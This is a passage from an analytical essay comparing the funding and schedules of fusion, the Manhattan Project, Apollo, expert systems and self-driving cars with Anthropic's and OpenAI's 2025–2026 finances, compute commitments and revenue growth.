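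Estimated completion dates can be too early even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose five teams honestly estimate that a machine will take 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years, and a funder backs the team that said 10. If the teams are equally competent, the machine will probably take closer to 20 years, and the funded project will be late.

A project that needs 20 years will slip by 10 if its leader promised it in 10, even if everything goes well. Some of fusion's slippage may therefore reflect the dates that researchers felt obliged to give, rather than delays in the work. But a project that misses its promised date can also lose its funding, which does delay the work.

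Executives at companies with customers also gain from optimistic dates, because share prices depend on what investors expect of the future. But sales make it easier for these companies to survive without such promises, and give outsiders some recent results to check the promises against.

### Two projects that had no sales and succeeded

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing were both threshold goals, with little to sell until they were finished. Neither project slipped for decades, so a lack of sales along the way is not enough by itself to cause delays that long.

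The Congressional Research Service compared their budgets with those of American energy research.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | US energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost, in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
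| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Apollo met its deadline. On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, with five months to spare. The programme cost $19.4 billion at the time, or $25.8 billion if facilities and overheads are included, as in a count by Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group.

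The Manhattan Project succeeded, but it fell behind schedule and spent $2.2 billion, about fifteen times its first budget of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, soon concluded that the early target dates were "wholly unrealistic". According to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, the project had missed all its initial delivery schedules for bomb material by the spring of 1944. It tested a bomb in July 1945, about two and a half years after President Roosevelt gave final approval.

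Both projects had a customer of sorts in the government, which wanted the result for itself and paid in advance, so the developers did not depend on sales of early versions.

### Money or better-understood science

Both projects had extraordinary financial support. By July 1961 Congress had authorised a space budget 60 percent larger than President Eisenhower had requested in January. In fiscal year 1966 Apollo alone received $3.0 billion, more than six times the largest annual budget for American magnetic fusion in the 1980s, even before adjusting for inflation. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to unlimited funding for the bomb, though they knew little about it.

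Scientists also understood both goals better than they later understood fusion, though not equally well. In 1961 the physics of reaching the Moon was centuries old, rockets had already carried people into space, and NASA's administrator had assured the vice president that a landing was technically possible. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission only a few years before the Manhattan Project began. They knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle and that splitting an atom releases far more energy than it takes, but they knew much less about how to use this. When Groves asked in October 1942 how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb, they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who had to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

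The project made up for much of this ignorance by spending more money. Groves thought time mattered more than money, so he paid for several methods at once instead of choosing between them. The project built factories for both uranium and plutonium, and used three ways of enriching uranium. Lenfle shows that the managers later stopped treating these three as rivals and fed the output of one into the next. The project also kept a small group working on a second bomb design, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. When the gun design failed for plutonium in July 1944, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the staff around the second design within two weeks. The bomb they tested a year later used that design.

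This unforeseen stage was as serious as the one in the model. It delayed the project by only about a year, partly because the backup already existed and partly because funding could increase in response.

Even at Los Alamos, money could not solve every problem quickly. Some of the scientists wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, and Oppenheimer assigned a few people to it. He and his colleagues judged it too new to be ready during the war, and the United States did not test a full-scale version until 1952. The comparison is imperfect because that group was smaller and had far less money than the others. The American "war on cancer" is a better example of generous funding applied to a poorly understood problem. President Nixon launched it in 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years, but supporters who had hoped for a cure by the country's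 bicentenary in 1976 were disappointed.

Artemis, NASA's current programme to return people to the Moon, is the reverse case. Engineers know that the goal is achievable, but money is scarcer. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Artemis will have spent about $105 billion between 2017 and its first landing. In 2019 the US government set a date of 2024 for that landing, and NASA now expects it in 2028. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* attributes some of the long schedule to the smaller budget. Other things have changed too, including how much risk to astronauts the public will accept.

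These few cases suggest that a threshold project needs both assured funding and a fairly well-understood goal to finish near its planned date, though a great deal of money can make up for moderate gaps in understanding. Fusion in the 1970s had a less certain scientific basis than Apollo and much less money, either of which would make delays likely.

Energy research received an average of $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, about the same as Apollo, but most observers consider it less successful. The Congressional Research Service points out that energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and that private companies and households would have to choose to buy the results. The Moon landing did not have to compete on price. A fusion programme on the scale of Apollo might produce surplus electricity much sooner, but that electricity would still have to compete on price with solar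 power and gas.

Assured funding can also end once a project has achieved its goal. Apollo's budget peaked three years before the first landing, the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, and no one has landed there since.

### Unknown difficulty as a rival cause

Threshold technologies may be late mainly because they are hard, rather than because nothing can be sold on the way. A technology that is so hard to build that it works badly for decades will have few buyers and will also miss its dates. Anyone comparing fusion with computer chips would then wrongly blame fusion's delays on its lack of customers.

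There is good evidence that some delays come from technical problems that more customers would not have solved. The National Ignition Facility was fully funded and still took 13 years to achieve ignition. The National Academies committee declined to predict when a large quantum computer would be built, warning that the work might reveal unanticipated challenges or need techniques that no one has invented. Researchers working on pig organ transplants had concentrated on the violent rejection that destroys an animal organ almost immediately. They assumed that once they solved this, the organs would behave much like human ones, but they found further immune barriers.

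However, difficulty and missing sales can both contribute to a delay. In the model, an underestimated task causes the ninth-stage delay in both columns of the table, but sales affect funding and so determine whether the delay lasts 3.5 years or 25.6. There are so few large threshold projects, and they differ so much, that nobody can say how much of fusion's delay came from difficulty and how much from missing sales.

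Error rates in quantum computing fell quickly even though there was hardly any useful product to sell, which is some evidence that difficulty matters more in the early stages.

### Investors' hopes in place of sales

Private investors can fund a developer for years in place of customers. They have put about $13 billion into fusion companies, and IonQ raised about $2 billion in a single share sale, far more than it earns in a year. In the model, this counts as more outside funding. If investors provide 30 units a year instead of 10, a developer with no sales finishes in 8.5 years, sooner than the developer funded partly by revenue.

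The lack of sales matters when something goes wrong. The unforeseen ninth stage takes the developer without sales 8.5 years, compared with 3.5 for the developer with sales. If investors halve their support after stage six, the developer without sales is delayed by 6.4 years and the other by one. Investors are also likely to halve their support at just that point, since learning that a project needs another expensive stage is a good reason to stop funding it. Brown and Michael describe entrepreneurs moving on to newer fields as expectations become more modest and share prices fall.

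Gisler and Sornette (2008) take a kinder view of such enthusiasm in *Bubbles in Society*. They describe the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000 people at its peak, as a bubble in which politicians, engineers and the public encouraged one another until they accepted risks and costs that sober calculation would have ruled out. They think society needs such bubbles because people rarely explore anything very uncertain without them.

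Gisler and Sornette's argument explains how a project with no sales can attract a huge effort. It is a weaker guide to whether the effort will succeed, because they chose Apollo, a famous success, to illustrate their theory. They also cite the argument that bubbles leave behind useful things, such as railways and communication networks that new owners take over cheaply after a crash. Half a railway network can still carry trains, but the buyer of a half-finished fusion plant would have no electricity to sell, although the project would leave trained engineers and perhaps a magnet factory.

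## What AI companies earn, what they spend, and who covers the difference

AI companies have paying customers as well as investors, so their accounts show how much of the research the customers pay for. Two of the largest developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US regulator before it sells shares to the public. It added third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI has filed a draft confidentially but postponed its share sale, so outsiders rely on leaked documents.

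### Anthropic's revenue and operating result

Anthropic began selling Claude in 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) reached about $100 million that year. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of about $390 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, a tool released in early 2025 that writes and edits software.

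The company's largest expense is compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that it uses to train its models and run them for customers.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 201% | −$2.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
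| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 58% | −$0.57 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research. The quarterly revenue figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The split between the first two quarters of 2026 is based on the profile's ratios of revenue to compute. Anthropic's compute costs were 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier.

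The second-quarter profit came partly from a compute shortage. Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand rose faster than planned, revenue grew while compute spending barely changed. In the third quarter the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity to keep up, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and paid much more for it than under its long contracts. That purchase is large enough to explain all of the $4.3 billion rise in compute spending over the quarter.

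The operating loss in the third quarter also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But the charge does not affect the ratio of revenue to compute, which fell from 2.08 to 1.72.

Revenue growth also slowed, from 144 percent between the first and second quarters to 47 percent between the second and third. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that monthly growth fell from 88 percent in February to 4 percent in September. Some of the slowdown may be a summer lull, and Sacra estimates that the run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October. Price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Rivals have also improved. Daily use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, rose tenfold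 between early August and late October, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, so it can fall quickly, but the company can't quickly reduce most of what it owes under its compute contracts.

### Why the net loss is so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue, but its operating loss was $1.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, loans the lender can swap for shares.

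Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion with the right to swap the loan for 1 percent of its shares. If the company is later worth $500 billion, those shares are worth $5 billion. Accounting rules then require the company to record the extra $4 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no money. The cost falls on the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company.

Anthropic's charge for such changes in value was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $94.3 billion, about nine-tenths of the net loss. Investors record corresponding gains. Amazon, which holds a large stake, reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

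In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) therefore calls the company profitable. He notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. He is right that the net loss is a poor guide to the business, and the cash figures are hard to dispute. But they cover only the past, and Anthropic has promised to pay for far more compute than it has used so far. They also leave out the shares it gives employees as part of their pay, which cost $2.2 billion in the first half of the year.

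### Serving customers and developing models

A commercial feedback loop needs sales that bring in more than it costs to make and deliver the product. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) separates the cost of serving customers from other compute spending as far as the prospectus allows. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running Claude for paying customers and, by the magazine's estimate, at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use.

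| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Running Claude for paying customers | 2.4 |
| Sales, marketing and partners' fees | 3.2 |
| Research and development | about 9.7 |
| Administration and other costs | about 1.7 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |

The research figure is inferred from OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a newsletter for finance executives. It calculated that counting half of Anthropic's research spending as a cost of serving customers would reduce the share of revenue left after serving costs from 85 to 55.5 percent. That difference implies research spending of about $9.7 billion, including salaries.

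After paying to serve customers and to reach them, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left, slightly more than it spent on research. A year earlier, it had about $20 million left and spent roughly $2 billion on research. Within twelve months, customers went from covering about 1 percent of its research spending to covering all of it.

The split between serving and research may make the company's finances look better than they are. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between uses. It also had too little capacity to meet demand, which held down the cost of serving. Its models also go out of date quickly. Those released between April and September 2026 brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. A chip maker or software company can sell a design for years after paying for it, but Anthropic has to keep paying for new models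 to keep its customers. OnlyCFO adds that the margin would matter less if AI took over much of the work of building new models, which Anthropic hopes to achieve.

Even so, the new models made up 80 percent of revenue in the third quarter and brought in at least $13.6 billion, more than the company spent on all its research in the first half of the year. In the eight-stage model of a technology project described earlier, a year's sales of the newest product covered only half of its development cost.

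Research has also taken a growing share of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. In the first half of 2026 the ratio was at least 2.5 to 1. A company in trouble would save a lot at first by cutting research, but would then lose customers to rivals with newer models.

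### OpenAI's leaked accounts and its forecast

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) presents figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. Ed Zitron is a persistent critic of the AI industry, but the Financial Times independently verified the documents.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
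| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Administration | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion |

In both years, OpenAI spent slightly more on providing and selling its products than it earned in revenue. Investors therefore paid its entire $19.2 billion research bill in 2025. Zitron says he cannot see how the company will become profitable. But Anthropic was in nearly the same position in the first half of 2025, and it got out of it within a year because its revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Nobody outside OpenAI and its investors has seen equivalent accounts for 2026.

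OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion after it assigned part of the total to outside interests. As with Anthropic, much of the total came from changes in the value of financial instruments, which amounted to $41.6 billion in the year OpenAI became a for-profit company.

The best guide to OpenAI's plans is a July 2026 investor presentation seen by the Financial Times. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) gives its main figures. The company expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, totaling $840 billion over the five years. It plans to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure over the same period, more than its total expected revenue. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) reports another $262 billion in other costs, which leaves a shortfall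 of $278 billion. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March would run out in 2028.

These are the company's own projections for potential investors, and they change quickly. In February, OpenAI told investors that its compute would cost around $600 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Although that estimate had risen by July, the forecast shortfall shrank from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July.

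Dividing revenue by total spending shows how much of each company's bill its customers cover.

| Company and period | Revenue | Spending | Share covered by revenue | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $12.5 billion | 30% | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% | Audited, leaked |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion | 36% | Company filing |
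| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% | Company filing |
| OpenAI, 2026 to 2030 | $840 billion | $1,118 billion | 75% | Company forecast, leaked |

The last row measures cash and the others use ordinary accounting, so it is only roughly comparable with them. An outside auditor has checked Anthropic's annual figures, but quarterly figures in a prospectus are not usually fully audited.

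### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, the company has $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, these commitments would slightly exceed it, even before salaries and partners' fees. They are also about 1.8 times the company's annualized third-quarter spending on compute.

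The commitments total $895.4 billion and run until 2045, with about half falling due before the end of 2030. Published tallies differ because they count different contracts.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $314 billion | Purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, without leases |
| $417 billion | Bloomberg's count of commitments made between the end of 2025 and the first filing |
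| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of the deals named in the first filing, including $145–170 billion with no fixed price |
| $895 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started, but without the deals that have no fixed price |
| $1,040–1,065 billion | Anthropic's total plus the deals that have no fixed price |

The deals without a fixed price are for more of Google's AI chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031, and for AMD chips. Without them, the deals Tom's Hardware added up come to about $637 billion. Anthropic's own total is about $260 billion higher, probably because it also includes many contracts that the prospectus does not describe individually.

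The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, compares a $110 billion deal with Amazon, lasting until 2036, and a deal to rent chips from SpaceX. The SpaceX deal is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either company can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines. SpaceX's chips are therefore the easiest capacity to give up, but also some of the most expensive, at about $3.1 billion a month once all are delivered.

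Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company buying compute years ahead could go bankrupt if its growth came a year late, or if its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. The founders write in the prospectus that their spending plans "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", and justify them by how fast AI is improving.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion. Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic and sell Claude through their cloud services. Their marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The three companies keep a fee on each sale, and Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier.

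Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. If Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends $10 billion renting Google's computers, Google gains a stake in Anthropic and $10 billion in sales without any outside customer paying. This is a fair objection to treating supplier investment as independent evidence of the company's value. It applies less to Anthropic's revenue, because most of the money that comes through the cloud marketplaces is from businesses that use Claude there. Some large technology companies, including Microsoft, have also been big buyers of Claude. Anthropic's five largest customers, which the prospectus does not name, account for about a quarter of its revenue.

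In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its investors, $17.2 billion for services, about half of all its costs. Microsoft and the Japanese investor SoftBank, another shareholder, supplied about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

Lenders also provide some of the money. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. Broadcom announced another for $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. The debt does not count as Anthropic's borrowing, but the company that borrowed the money needs Anthropic's rent to repay it. Broadcom earns money by supplying the chips and would lose a great deal if Anthropic stopped paying.

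The credit rating agency Moody's estimates that the five largest cloud companies have $2.8 trillion in commitments off their balance sheets, according to the Irish Times. These are leases and contracts for data centres that will serve the companies' own AI products and customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic warns investors that it may not get all the capacity it has ordered if its partners cannot raise the money to buy chips.

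The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 by selling about 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, the largest initial share sale on record. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which supply chips or computing power to the industry. Suppliers provided about a quarter of the $107.3 billion total.

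These suppliers are protecting a customer, whereas IBM bought its stake in Intel to protect a supplier. Their $26 billion purchase is about 3 percent of what Anthropic has committed to spend, so for them it is much like a small discount given to secure a very large order.

### What customers get for the money

Paying customers are good evidence that a product is useful, but weaker evidence that it makes them richer. Businesses that were Anthropic customers a year ago now spend, on average, about nine times as much as they did then. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, and together they supplied 74 percent of revenue. Firms would be unlikely to increase their spending that much on something that didn't help them. However, they may also be experimenting, or may fear falling behind competitors who use AI. OnlyCFO is not sure that most customers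 have seen their revenue grow faster or their costs fall.

Users can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, the research organisation METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is little evidence of how Claude Code affects programmers' speed today. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason for caution when a company reports its own gains.

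Anthropic's prospectus describes how particular customers have benefited. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from an investment newsletter, found the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences, but much less so in the rest of the economy. Companies pick their best examples for a prospectus, so weak ones suggest that stronger ones were hard to find. This matters because Anthropic justifies its spending by pointing to all the world's office and professional work, which it values at more than $40 trillion a year. By comparison, it puts pharmaceutical companies' spending at $2 trillion, and cybersecurity is a market of about $300 billion.

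Outside software, the accounting firm PwC reported cutting one insurance process from ten weeks to ten days, according to Sacra. But PwC sells Claude-based services to its clients. A faster process also raises profit only if the firm does more business or pays for fewer hours of work.

Some of the largest buyers are already spending more carefully. Early in 2026, companies were briefly keen to use as much AI as possible, but many now limit their engineers' spending on it. Meta and Microsoft, both big buyers of Claude, have been steering staff towards their own tools. That could mean Claude was worth less than it cost, or that AI coding tools are valuable enough for a large company to build its own. Either would reduce Anthropic's sales, but only the first would be bad news for AI revenue as a whole.

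Another part of the revenue is weak evidence of ordinary customers' gains. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in nine months, came from customers who were breaking its rules. OnlyCFO believes most of them were other AI developers using Claude's answers to improve their own models.

### If revenue stopped growing

Anthropic's current sales already cover its current research, so the main uncertainty is whether it can pay for the compute it has ordered for later. Its costs other than compute, excluding the donation charge, were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $23 billion a year. If those costs held steady and revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the company would lose about $25 billion in the first year in which it had to pay $70 billion of compute commitments.

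The remaining commitments before the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year, and the annual loss would rise to about $71 billion. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised $107 billion in the share sale. That $239 billion would last until about the autumn of 2030. Cancelling the SpaceX contract would make the money last longer, while the deals without a fixed price or a fall in revenue would use it up sooner.

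Anthropic could therefore survive several years without growth, but it could not then pay for everything it has ordered. To keep compute at the third quarter's 58 percent of revenue, it would need about $200 billion in annual revenue by around 2029, almost three times the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the commitments to pay off. Reaching $200 billion would take growth of roughly 50 percent a year. Anthropic grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone, even though the quarter was disappointing, but few companies of any size have grown 50 percent a year for three years.

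Buyers of Anthropic's shares are paying for that growth. At $83 a share, the company is worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. The $107 billion it raised would cover more than five years of research at the rate of early 2026, when revenue from customers already covered research costs. The new money will mostly pay for a much larger operation.

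A loss of investor confidence would affect OpenAI sooner. By its own forecast, it needs investors to cover a quarter of its spending until 2030, even if revenue grows tenfold. If revenue grew only fivefold, rising in equal yearly steps to $180 billion in 2030, revenue over the five years would total $540 billion. Unless the company cut its spending, the shortfall would be about $578 billion.

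## Expert systems and self-driving cars: early revenue with a goal that moved away

Anthropic's customers already pay for its research, but that is a reason to expect AGI on time only if customers' money usually has that effect. The argument that AI will avoid fusion's record of slipping dates has three premises:

1. Predicted dates recede mainly when developers have nothing to sell on the way.
2. AI companies have something to sell at each step.
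3. AI companies spend the money on work that leads to AGI.

The companies' accounts support the claim that AI sells at each step, but they don't show whether sales keep dates from slipping or whether the money goes towards AGI. Expert systems, the main commercial AI products of the 1980s, and self-driving cars can help test both questions. Companies in each field found paying customers early, but the larger goal still moved further away.

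### Rules written by hand

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist by following rules written by people. Each rule pairs a condition with an action. In a program that checks computer orders, one rule might be to add a cabinet when an order includes a disk drive and no cabinet has room for it. The program keeps a list of facts about the order, looks for a rule whose condition matches them, and carries out the action. This changes the facts, so another rule may now apply. The program repeats this process until no rule applies.

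The rules came from specialists. KubeDojo's online history *The Rule-Based Fortune* describes how the specialists taught the program's builders, checked its results and pointed out cases it had missed. The builders then added rules for those cases.

The best-known expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest American computer makers, used to check its orders. Salespeople chose about 90 components for a typical computer from tens of thousands, and many combinations did not fit together. The company began working on the problem with John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, in 1978 and put XCON into use in 1981. By the late 1980s XCON configured almost every computer that Digital sold and saved $25 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. That was about a quarter of 1 percent of Digital's annual revenue, which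 was then around $10 billion.

Other large companies followed. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) covered projects at IBM, Toyota and American Express. By then, the chemical company Du Pont was using about 100 expert systems, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year. The AI industry's sales, including the special computers that ran many of the systems, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to more than $1 billion in 1988.

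Outsiders could not easily check the claimed savings. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes a 1984 conference where a speaker from United Airlines said a flight-pricing system was worth more than $100 million a year. The writer assumed that he had misspoken, though others in the audience believed him. Teknowledge, a company that sold tools for building expert systems, usually demonstrated them with a program that chose wine using about 40 rules.

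### Why the boom ended

Digital had to keep updating XCON because its computers kept changing. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that the program had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changes every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so Digital developed a new programming language to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

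A company that wanted an expert system for a different job also had to write new rules with different specialists, because rules about disk drives don't help assess a loan. It could reuse the software that matched rules to facts, but writing the rules and keeping them current took most of the effort. Building many expert systems therefore probably did little to make the next one cheaper, whereas chip makers could apply much of what they learned to the next generation of chips.

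The hardware makers failed first. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, specialised computers that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and were named after the programming language AI researchers preferred. By 1987 general-purpose workstations could run the same programs for much less, and sales of Lisp machines collapsed. Some expert-system companies moved their software to these cheaper machines, but software sales also disappointed because customers had found the systems expensive to maintain and useful only for narrow jobs.

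Governments had paid for more ambitious work. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. The US agency DARPA started a large AI programme the next year, partly in response. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply from 1987, and the Japanese programme ended in 1992 without producing the machines its planners had described. Researchers call this downturn the second AI winter, and many companies avoided the term "AI" for years afterwards.

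Companies still use hand-written rules to configure products and approve loans, but these rules have not led to AGI. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down enough common sense for a computer to reason about everyday life. His team wrote millions of rules over the following decades without reaching that goal. Today's AI models grew out of neural networks, which learn from examples and earned very little money in the 1980s.

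Most of that decade's AI revenue therefore paid for a method that today's developers have largely abandoned, which shows that AI sales do not always fund progress towards AGI. The example is weaker evidence about current AI companies, because Digital wanted to ship complete computers and had no reason to spend XCON's savings on general intelligence.

### Two ways to pay for a self-driving car

Developers of self-driving cars disagreed about whether to sell an early version. Tesla and Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, sell driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person watches the road. Mobileye had revenue of about $1.7 billion in 2024. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, set out to remove the driver and had almost nothing to sell for its first decade.

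Google tried driver assistance around 2013, when it let some employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways, as long as they kept watching the road. Video from the cars showed some employees using their phones and falling asleep. The team gave up on driver assistance because it thought people would trust such a system too much.

Companies on both routes announced dates and missed them.

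| Company and year | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless taxis in 2021 | Argo AI, which Ford had backed to develop them, closed in 2022 |
| Tesla, 2016 | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
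| General Motors, 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to a million trips a day with 20,000 new cars, by about 2022 | About 71,000 paid trips a day in 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019 | A million driverless taxis in 2020 | Tesla's first paid taxi rides came in 2025, with an employee on board |

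Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving would arrive within about a year. The date kept receding, as in the joke about fusion, even though Tesla had billions of dollars in sales. Selling a product may even have encouraged the predictions, because from 2016 Tesla charged car buyers thousands of dollars for a package called Full Self-Driving, and much of what they paid for was abilities the car did not yet have.

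### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, and it now serves 15 markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo usually starts with part of a city. Its San Diego service, for example, covered about 50 square miles when it opened (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*).

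California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026) analyses them up to September in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Some of the second-quarter figures in the table are calculated from the percentage changes he gives.

| Waymo in California | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28 million | 33.3 million |
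| Share of miles with no passenger | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

Waymo gave a record number of rides in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Over the whole quarter, though, rides fell slightly while its cars drove more miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas. Staff in remote centres helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per 100 rides, and the need for help rose in line with the miles driven.

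The collision rate improved, but it includes any contact, however minor, so it is not comparable with police figures for human drivers. Waymo's researchers studied its first 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. The company stands to benefit from that result, but it published its method and the sample is large.

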